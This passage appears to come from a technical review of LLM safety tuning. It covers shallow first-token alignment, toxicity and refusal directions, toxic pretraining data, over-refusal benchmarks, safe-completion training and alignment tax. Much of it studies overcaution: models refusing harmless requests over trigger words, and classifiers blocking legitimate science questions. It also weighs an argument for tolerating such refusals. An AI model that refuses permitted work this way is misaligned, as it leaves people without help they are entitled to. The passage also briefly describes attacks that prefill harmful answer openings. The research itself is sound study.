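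Here P is the tuned model's distribution, Q is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the tuned model favours tokens that are unlikely under the base model. With only two possible tokens, the divergence is 1.76 if the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9. It is 0.02 if the tuned model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 to each.

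Qi and colleagues calculated the divergence at every token position in harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. It was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Tuning had made the opening of a harmful answer much less likely but had hardly changed the probabilities of the rest.

A second experiment explains why such a small change is enough. The researchers started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the models continue. The share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma-7B. With four other refusal openings, the share was between 2.7% and 16.4%. The base models' training data contains many refusals, and the models continue a refusal as that text usually does, so tuning mainly has to raise the probability of the opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its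 responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The training methods also put little pressure on a model to change more than the start of its answers. If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely even if every later probability stays the same. In supervised training, the refusals people write begin at the first token, so the model is never trained to refuse after a harmful beginning. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful beginnings to penalise. Both models in the study had been through preference training, so the measurements cannot show which stage concentrated the changes at the start, but the argument applies to each stage.

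They propose a remedy that is itself a form of supervised training. They wrote 256 "safety recovery" examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal directly followed the request. Otherwise, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful response came before the refusal, and the loss covered only the refusal. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary Alpaca requests with the model's own earlier responses, weighting the loss 0.2 for the safety examples and 0.8 for the ordinary ones.

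After this training, the differences between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model extended much further into harmful responses. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. It resisted three kinds of deliberate attack better, though one of them still succeeded 19% of the time. The researchers had to add the examples to a model that had already been tuned, so they could not test the effect of using them to tune a base model.

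Preference training can also deepen the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of DPO that presents its training pairs in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses each token in unsafe responses. Between token positions 20 and 100, this measure was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version.

Even if tuning has only a shallow effect on the output, the model can represent a response as harmful internally when this doesn't show in the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a tuned model's internal state become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. These signs are weak at the tokens of the response itself, but they show up when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the internal state there.

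### Toxicity and refusal in activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Many concepts correspond to a *direction* in these numbers, meaning a pattern that grows stronger when the concept is present. A simple way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another.

The most detailed account of how training suppresses toxicity inside a model concerns DPO, not supervised tuning. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019. Each of its layers contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, then selected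 the 128 neurons whose vectors best matched the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors raise the probability of swear words or insults.

Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic vectors were still there, but their neurons had become less active. They concluded that many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the patterns that activate those neurons.

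*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by Lee, corrects part of this account. The researchers took four base models and set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity they have after DPO. These neurons accounted for only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, with a net reduction.

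Both papers support the view that DPO suppresses toxicity without removing the mechanisms that produce it. Supervised tuning may work differently, because its loss has no term for bad responses.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base Llama-3.1-8B with a version whose only further training was supervised tuning on the public Tülu 3 dataset, and with Meta's fully trained version. To locate factual knowledge, they swapped activations between a true statement and a false one and recorded which swaps changed whether the model labelled a statement true or false. The resulting maps for the base and supervised models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also barely changed. A classifier trained to separate them using the base model's activations was about as accurate on the supervised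 model's activations as one trained on the supervised model itself.

The results for refusal were different. The base model refused 21 of 100 harmful requests, the supervised model 99 and Meta's version 98, while none of them refused more than 1% of harmless requests. The refusal directions in the base and supervised models also had very little in common. This suggests that supervised training reorganised how the model represents requests it should refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning only selects among existing styles.

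Another possible explanation is that the base model's direction mostly reflects a difference in topic, because Du and colleagues calculated it from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the base model seldom refuses. They also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of the response, where tuning changes style the most. The supervised model's refusal direction does affect the base model, so the base model must already have some of what it needs to refuse.

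Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether these refusals and safety refusals share a mechanism. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests. In each set, one request concerns something fictional or unknowable, one concerns something real but sensitive, and each has a near-identical partner that the model should answer. For example, a set might include one request for a nonexistent person's phone number and another for a real private individual's.

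Commercial models learn knowledge refusals and safety refusals at different stages from undisclosed data, so Son and colleagues trained three models on both kinds in a controlled order. Training on knowledge refusals first preserved general ability. The reverse order produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows how further tuning adjusts refusals, not how they first arise.

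For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed a direction, the average difference in activations between the requests to refuse and the requests paired with them. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models (three originals and three retrained versions). The similarity was slightly lower after the controlled training in every case, so the shared direction existed before that training.

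A classifier trained to tell safety refusals from their partners also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly. But a classifier trained on the knowledge cases classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The two kinds of refusal separated clearly only in the last layers, where knowledge refusals became associated with words such as "presently" and safety refusals with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues interpret this as a general commitment to refuse, followed by a specific reason. They kept only sets of requests on which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the pattern may be less clear in borderline cases.

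### Toxic text in pretraining

If tuning leaves a model able to produce toxic text, the way the model learns to represent toxicity during pretraining may affect how well later methods can suppress it. Most developers filter toxic documents out of pretraining data, but in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried adding them.

They pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on the same amount of C4, a large collection of cleaned web text. They then added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that toxic text made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

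One of these was *steering*, which shifts the model's activations away from a toxicity direction as it generates text. The researchers applied it at three strengths to the 30 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best distinguished toxic text. The supervised tuning and DPO used general-purpose data. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for models whose training data contained no toxic text or 10% toxic text. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

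| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
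| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with any one of the treatments it ended up less toxic than that model. The benefit began to shrink when toxic text made up more than roughly 10% to 15% of the training data.

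Supervised tuning lowered the ToxiGen score by 11.9 points in the model trained with toxic text and by 2.1 points in the clean one. Most of that difference offset the first model's higher starting score, so the final scores were only 1.7 points apart, compared with 11.4 points after DPO. The paper's title therefore fits steering and DPO much better than instruction tuning, at least with general data that does not target toxicity.

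Li and colleagues attribute the result to how separately the model represents toxicity from other concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap. The paper defines the *entanglement* of a concept as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. If toxicity is highly entangled, pushing the model away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 for 12 concepts in four dimensions.

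They trained a toy model of that size on artificial sequences. When one type of sequence was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than the others, and adding more of that type reduced the difference. In Olmo-1B, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from each attention head. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained on clean text, and more heads gave especially high accuracy. This is consistent with the explanation, but they did not measure entanglement directly in Olmo-1B, and a concept can become easier to detect without becoming less entangled with others. The experiment also used one small model and an extreme source of toxic text, so it does not show that 10% is the right amount for larger models.

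Evidence from filtering pretraining data is similar. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Removing more toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that identified toxicity best were pretrained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents.

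Filtering also shrinks the dataset, which could explain some of the harm to other abilities, but probably not all of it. Removing the most toxic 5% of documents lowered average question-answering performance by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%.

A third option is to keep the toxic text and label it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did this at Nvidia with a method called INST. They scored passages for toxicity with Perspective and put a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before 90% of those that scored below 0.1. They put a similar sentence, marking the text as toxic, before 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. About 65% of the data stayed unlabelled.

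With the non-toxic label before each prompt in RealToxicityPrompts, models trained on labelled data had a 61% lower toxicity probability than models trained on unlabelled data. Without the label in the prompt, the reduction was 7%, so labelling did little to change the models' default behaviour. Filtering, which replaced toxic passages with non-toxic ones, reduced toxicity probability by 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion weights, the reductions were 70% for labelling and 20% for filtering.

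These results suggest that filtering does not always weaken recognition. The filtered models were 2.5% better than the baseline at detecting social bias, and the labelled models were 1.3% better. But when Prabhumoye and colleagues removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, bias detection got 8% worse. Their main filter removed only 4% of passages, whereas Longpre and colleagues removed up to 39% of documents. Filtering may do little damage if it removes only a small share of the data and that data is replaced.

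The benefit of labelling also varies with the test. When Li and colleagues tested INST on Olmo-1B, it cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning, so it remains unknown whether instruction tuning could make the labelled model's non-toxic mode its default.

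## Tests of refusal on harmless requests

A programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. Kim and Kim put this question to a base model whose prompt included a few examples of refused requests. The model replied that "killing a Python process is not something I can assist with". When the examples explained what was wrong with the harmful requests but left out the refusal sentence, the model gave instructions for stopping the process.

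The first reply is an over-refusal. Training on refusals can cause this because supervised training rewards any rule that predicts the right response. Suppose a dataset has 50 requests containing the word "kill", all violent and all refused. Refusing requests to hurt people fits this data perfectly, but so does refusing any request containing "kill". The two rules give different results only on requests like the Python question, which the dataset lacks. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their own data had the same gap.

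### XSTest and its two halves

The Python question comes from XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. XSTest has 250 safe prompts in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with a second, violent meaning, and others include figures of speech, requests for definitions and questions about historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with the safe ones, such as a question about killing a person. A model that reacts to the word "kill" instead of recognising intent will treat the two questions alike, rather than answering only the one about Python.

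Results from one half mean little without the other. The two models in this table are invented:

| Invented model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | All prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 250 (2%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 285 of 450 (63%) |
| B | 30 of 250 (12%) | 194 of 200 (97%) | 414 of 450 (92%) |

Model A looks much better on the safe prompts alone because it hardly refuses anything, while a model that refused everything would beat both models on the unsafe prompts alone.

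Real models differ in the same way. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 96% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 85% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the Mistral model also complied with 69% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 7% and 4% for Llama.

A single combined score can hide differences between models. Kim and Kim use F1, which combines the share of safe prompts a model answers with the share of its answers that went to safe prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both scored 0.87, yet the Qwen model complied with 25% of the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct.

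XSTest is also small. With 250 prompts, a refusal rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models could be chance. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) lists several later tests by topic. OKTest has the same kind of safe prompt as XSTest, PHTest generates such prompts automatically, OR-Bench does so on a larger scale, and FalseReject focuses on requests whose context makes them safe.

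Some answers are hard to classify as refusals or compliance. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave some general tips. Kim and Kim call this pseudo-compliance and count it as a refusal. Their strict automatic judge classed 71% of one model's answers to XSTest's safe prompts as compliant, while human raters classed 74% as compliant. A looser judge, which they used for harmful requests, classed 81% as compliant. Two papers can therefore report over-refusal rates ten points apart for the same answers.

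### Which part of a refusal causes the error

In their main experiment, Kim and Kim tested whether the form of the safe responses contributes to over-refusal. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,024 examples from Alpaca and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. Most responses in that safety dataset open with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give reasons.

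A larger Llama model rewrote the 256 responses in several ways. Some versions moved the refusal sentence or removed it, and others removed the reasons. Two further versions had reasons only. The generic one spoke of "this kind of behavior", while the specific one named the requested act and its danger. The requests stayed the same throughout. These are the results for Llama:

| Form of the safe responses | XSTest safe prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | AdvBench: complied | MaliciousInstruct: complied |
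|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 61% | 59% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal in the middle of the reasons | 42% | 48% | 3% | 3% |
| Reasons, then refusal | 40% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal only | 52% | 56% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 40% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons only, generic | 34% | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only, specific to the request | 20% | 28% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the refusal sentence from the training responses, leaving only the reasons, halved one model's over-refusal on XSTest. Three other models improved by similar amounts, as did larger ones. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, refused 50% of the safe prompts after training on refusals with reasons and 25% after training on reasons alone.

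The loss in safety was small but uneven. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so the rise from 2% to 6% is four responses, and with GPT-5.1 as the judge the rise was from 0% to 2%. On four sets of harder prompts, many of them designed to get around refusals, the Llama model complied with 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both parts. But with 512 safety examples instead of 256, Mistral complied with 12% of MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on reasons alone, compared with 3% after training on both parts. With 2,048 examples, the gap was one percentage point.

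The length of the reasons does not explain their benefit. When Kim and Kim cut them to a single sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, Llama refused only 26% of XSTest's safe prompts.

A fixed opening in the safety examples seems to cause many of the refusals of safe prompts, whatever the opening says. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons in every safety example, Llama refused 56% of the safe prompts, almost as many as with a real refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones lowered Llama's rate from 61% to 45% but did not help Gemma. With a fixed opening, the first token can determine the whole response, and Qi and colleagues found that tuning has its largest effect on that token.

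Measurements of the first token support this. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

H = − Σₓ p(x) · log p(x)

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and log n if n tokens are equally likely. On AdvBench, Llama's average entropy at the first token was 0.04 after training on refusals with reasons, which corresponds to a probability of over 99% for one token. After training on reasons alone, it was 1.11, equivalent to about three equally likely tokens.

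Kim and Kim also blanked out each word of a prompt in turn to see which words affected this entropy most. In the model trained on reasons, the most influential words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. In the model trained with refusals, they did so in 7 prompts, and in 48 they were words that sounded risky.

The most direct test used five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, the researchers trained a model whose 256 safety examples included a refusal sentence only when the request contained that word (about 51 examples). Each model then answered 50 harmless requests for each of the five words. Adding refusals to the "shoot" examples cut Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests from 88% to 72% and left its compliance for the other four words mostly unchanged.

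In 18 of the 20 such tests across the four base models, the model trained to refuse a word complied least often with requests containing it. The effect was not always specific to that word. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% or less whichever word it was trained to refuse, and its compliance with "kill" requests fell by only three prompts.

More safety data widened the gap between the two approaches. As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama refused rose from 52% to 84% when the examples contained only refusals, from 29% to 30% when they contained only reasons, and from 61% to 65% when they contained both.

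Kim and Kim used only the safe half of XSTest and took their harmful requests from other sets, including AdvBench. Requests in AdvBench are usually blunt, so a model can refuse them for their vocabulary alone. The unsafe half of XSTest would have better tested whether the models had learned to distinguish intent from wording. All the models in the experiment also had very little training by commercial standards. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 15% of the safe prompts, fewer than any version in the table.

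### A separate constraint for each example

Ordinary supervised training minimises an average, and an average can look good while some examples go badly wrong. If a model refuses one dangerous request with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.41, the average is 0.70, but the second request will usually succeed. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for every training example instead. Their model should stay as close as possible to a helpful reference model on harmless requests, subject to two conditions:

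P(refusal | x) ≥ a for every unsafe request x

P(refusal | x) ≤ b for every harmless request x

The second condition targets over-refusal. To enforce both, the method gives each example i its own weight λᵢ and adds a penalty to the loss:

α · max(0, vᵢ + λᵢ / 2α)²

Here vᵢ is how far the model exceeds the limit for that example, and α is a fixed constant. The weight grows while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it by some margin, so training focuses on the difficult examples. Some limits may be unreasonable, for instance because an example is mislabeled, so a variant of the method allows a limit to loosen in exchange for a penalty.

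Hounie and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, using 1,000 long Alpaca examples and about 12,000 safety examples. The model refused 100% of unsafe test prompts, and its length-adjusted win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Methods that constrained only the average, and an existing safety version of DPO, reached the same refusal rate, but their win rates fell by 9%.

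That is a better trade-off, but it is weak evidence on the Python question, because the win rate measures the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca, few of which sound dangerous. The method also raises the probability of the refusal answer itself, and Kim and Kim's results suggest that a standard refusal is what makes a model depend on surface wording. An obvious next experiment would be to add harmless lookalikes to the second condition.

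### Does rewording change the answer?

A model that reacts to particular words should sometimes accept one wording of a request and refuse another. An ordinary refusal rate cannot show this. If each request in a test has five wordings and a model refuses 5% of the prompts, it could be refusing every wording of one request in 20 or a single wording of one request in four.

Anonto and colleagues built the ParaGuard dataset to look for such inconsistency. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests, generated five rewordings of each, and kept the rewordings that passed automatic checks of meaning and safety. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it accepted. They scored the contrast using the model's word representations, its token probabilities and how predictable each prompt was to the model. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts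 with a score of at least 0.75.

| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refused prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts but had very different confusion rates. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent.

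The confusion rate is not the share of requests for which rewording flips the decision, although its name suggests something similar. The five accepted prompts can come from anywhere in the dataset, so a refused prompt gets a score even if the model refused all its rewordings. Half of the score depends on how predictable the prompts are, which may have little to do with refusal. The check on meaning was loose, and the safety check kept prompts with moderate risk scores, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. A count of requests with mixed decisions would better show how often rewording changes the decision.

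### From judging the request to judging the answer

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI give an example of a model answering or refusing a request for the same information depending on its wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, for the battery type, current and wiring needed to set off a small firework charge from 25 metres away. The model gave a full answer with figures when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but a one-line refusal when it was phrased as "tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

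OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. That works badly for *dual-use* requests, which have both honest and harmful uses, because the user's intent is rarely clear from the wording. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company switched to *safe-completion* training, which is based on whether the answer is safe.

The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy for that kind of content. It reasons about the policy and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a short reason and suggests alternatives. A second model discards unsafe answers. Each training example contains the original request without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the answer, so the new model has to learn to apply the policy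 from memory.

In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores each answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s

A refusal that offers useful alternatives earns more reward than either unsafe help or a bare refusal. With made-up scores for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), detailed instructions for a bomb might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with useful alternatives might get h = 0.5 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.5.

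Yuan and colleagues say the change is mainly to reinforcement learning, and that the supervised stage supplies the initial behaviour. Their experiments replace both stages together, so the results cannot show how much supervised training on the three kinds of response would achieve alone.

"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" reports two comparisons on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. The other was between two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In the smaller pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on malicious and benign prompts. A model also graded the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. With safe-completion training, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts and by small amounts on dual-use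 and benign ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts is the least informative result about over-refusal. The scale gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for useful alternatives, so a model can gain a point or two on these prompts by refusing more informatively. Over-refusal would show up on the benign prompts, where the gain was small, but the paper reports helpfulness scores for those prompts instead of a refusal rate.

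Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The rest were ties.

Mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders put 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the controlled safe-completion model matched the refusal-trained one on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. The prompts included harmless lookalikes, so this is the closest the paper comes to testing over-refusal.

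For the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give any figures, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered a circuit template with the numbers left out. A professional who needed the numbers would still not have them, and Kim and Kim's strict judge would probably call the reply a refusal. On this prompt, the new training produced a reply that was more cautious than o3's and more useful than a flat refusal. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026), a method with a related aim, keeps the refusal and steers activations so that the model adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

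### Refusals in the models of 2026

Developers now often put separate classifiers around a tuned model, and users may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier blocked their request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to be cautious and said they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. That figure includes justified triggers as well as mistaken ones, so it is not an over-refusal rate. Anthropic's system card reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for the model itself on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

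The classifiers affected people unevenly, which averages don't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports refusal rates from outside tests of Fable 5. Vals AI, a testing company, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks because the system flagged science questions and switched to the older model partway through.

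By September 2026, Anthropic had reduced false positives for the next version, Fable 5.1, below their level at Fable 5's launch. It kept a wide margin because the new model was better at hacking, and expected the classifiers to continue blocking some harmless uses.

Tuned models can still refuse more harmless requests as they get better at refusing harmful ones. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

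### Is some over-refusal worth the price?

The case for tolerating over-refusal rests on unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious one, and B the benefit lost by refusing an honest one. Refusing is better when pH > (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B / (B + H)

If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A developer applying this rule would refuse a type of request even if 99% of the people making it were honest. For help with a biological weapon, H could be far larger. A fallback model also lowers B, since the honest user still gets an answer. Anthropic argued that its cautious settings let it release Fable 5 both safely and quickly.

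Critics can accept the formula but dispute its inputs. B is not small for a biologist or security researcher whose requests the system refuses nearly every time, and some of their work protects people. Anonto and colleagues add that frequent false refusals push developers to loosen their safeguards, which can leave a model less safe overall. The formula also allows only two choices, but a partial answer may keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short summary of its method, OpenAI aims to improve safety and helpfulness together.

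The argument that wrongly complying does more harm than wrongly refusing is strongest for requests that really could be dangerous. It does not justify refusals triggered by a single word, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process, where the chance of harm is practically zero. Kim and Kim's Llama model refused 61% of XSTest's safe prompts after one form of safety training and 29% after another, but it complied with about 20% of the harder harmful prompts both times, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve safety.

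## Knowledge and reasoning scores before and after tuning

Over-refusal makes a model less useful, and tuning can also make its answers worse. An *alignment tax* is a loss of ability caused by training meant to improve a model's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a high alignment tax gives people a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues saw clear losses on four public tests. SQuAD v2 and DROP ask questions about a passage in the prompt, and DROP's questions often need counting or comparison. HellaSwag asks which sentence most sensibly continues a description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. These are the scores of the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt included worked examples:

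| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The reported alignment tax is the drop from GPT-3 to the model trained with reinforcement learning, so it cannot be attributed entirely to supervised tuning. On SQuAD, the supervised-only model lost 3.9 points and the reinforcement learning model lost 17.8. On translation, they lost 4.9 and 13.4 points. The supervised-only model did worse than the reinforcement learning model only on HellaSwag. These comparisons separate the effects of the two training stages only roughly, because reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model.

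To recover the lost scores, the researchers added eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning attempt and multiplied their effect on the weights by 27.8. This roughly doubled the training time. The SQuAD score recovered fully and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the DROP and translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. Penalizing the 1.3-billion-weight model more heavily for drifting from GPT-3 did not restore its SQuAD and DROP scores, even at 100 times the usual strength.

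Some apparent losses depend on the prompt. Without worked examples, the supervised-only model scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5, but with examples it matched GPT-3. A model that could no longer reason about the passages should do badly with or without examples, so much of the gap without examples probably comes from the form of the answers.

DROP's scoring rule can penalize a correct answer for containing extra words. The rule uses F1, which combines the share of the expected words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that were expected. One question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a model replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The reply contains all three expected words, but they make up only three of its 12 words. If every word counts, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 +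 0.25), or 0.4, so the reply loses 60% of the credit.

### One base model, many datasets

The dataset comparison by Wang and colleagues gives cleaner evidence because their models had only supervised tuning. The table shows some of their results for LLaMA 13B. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, GSM tests grade-school maths, BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in 11 languages.

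| Training data | MMLU | GSM | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 |
| Self-instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
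| Full mixture (Tülu) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 |

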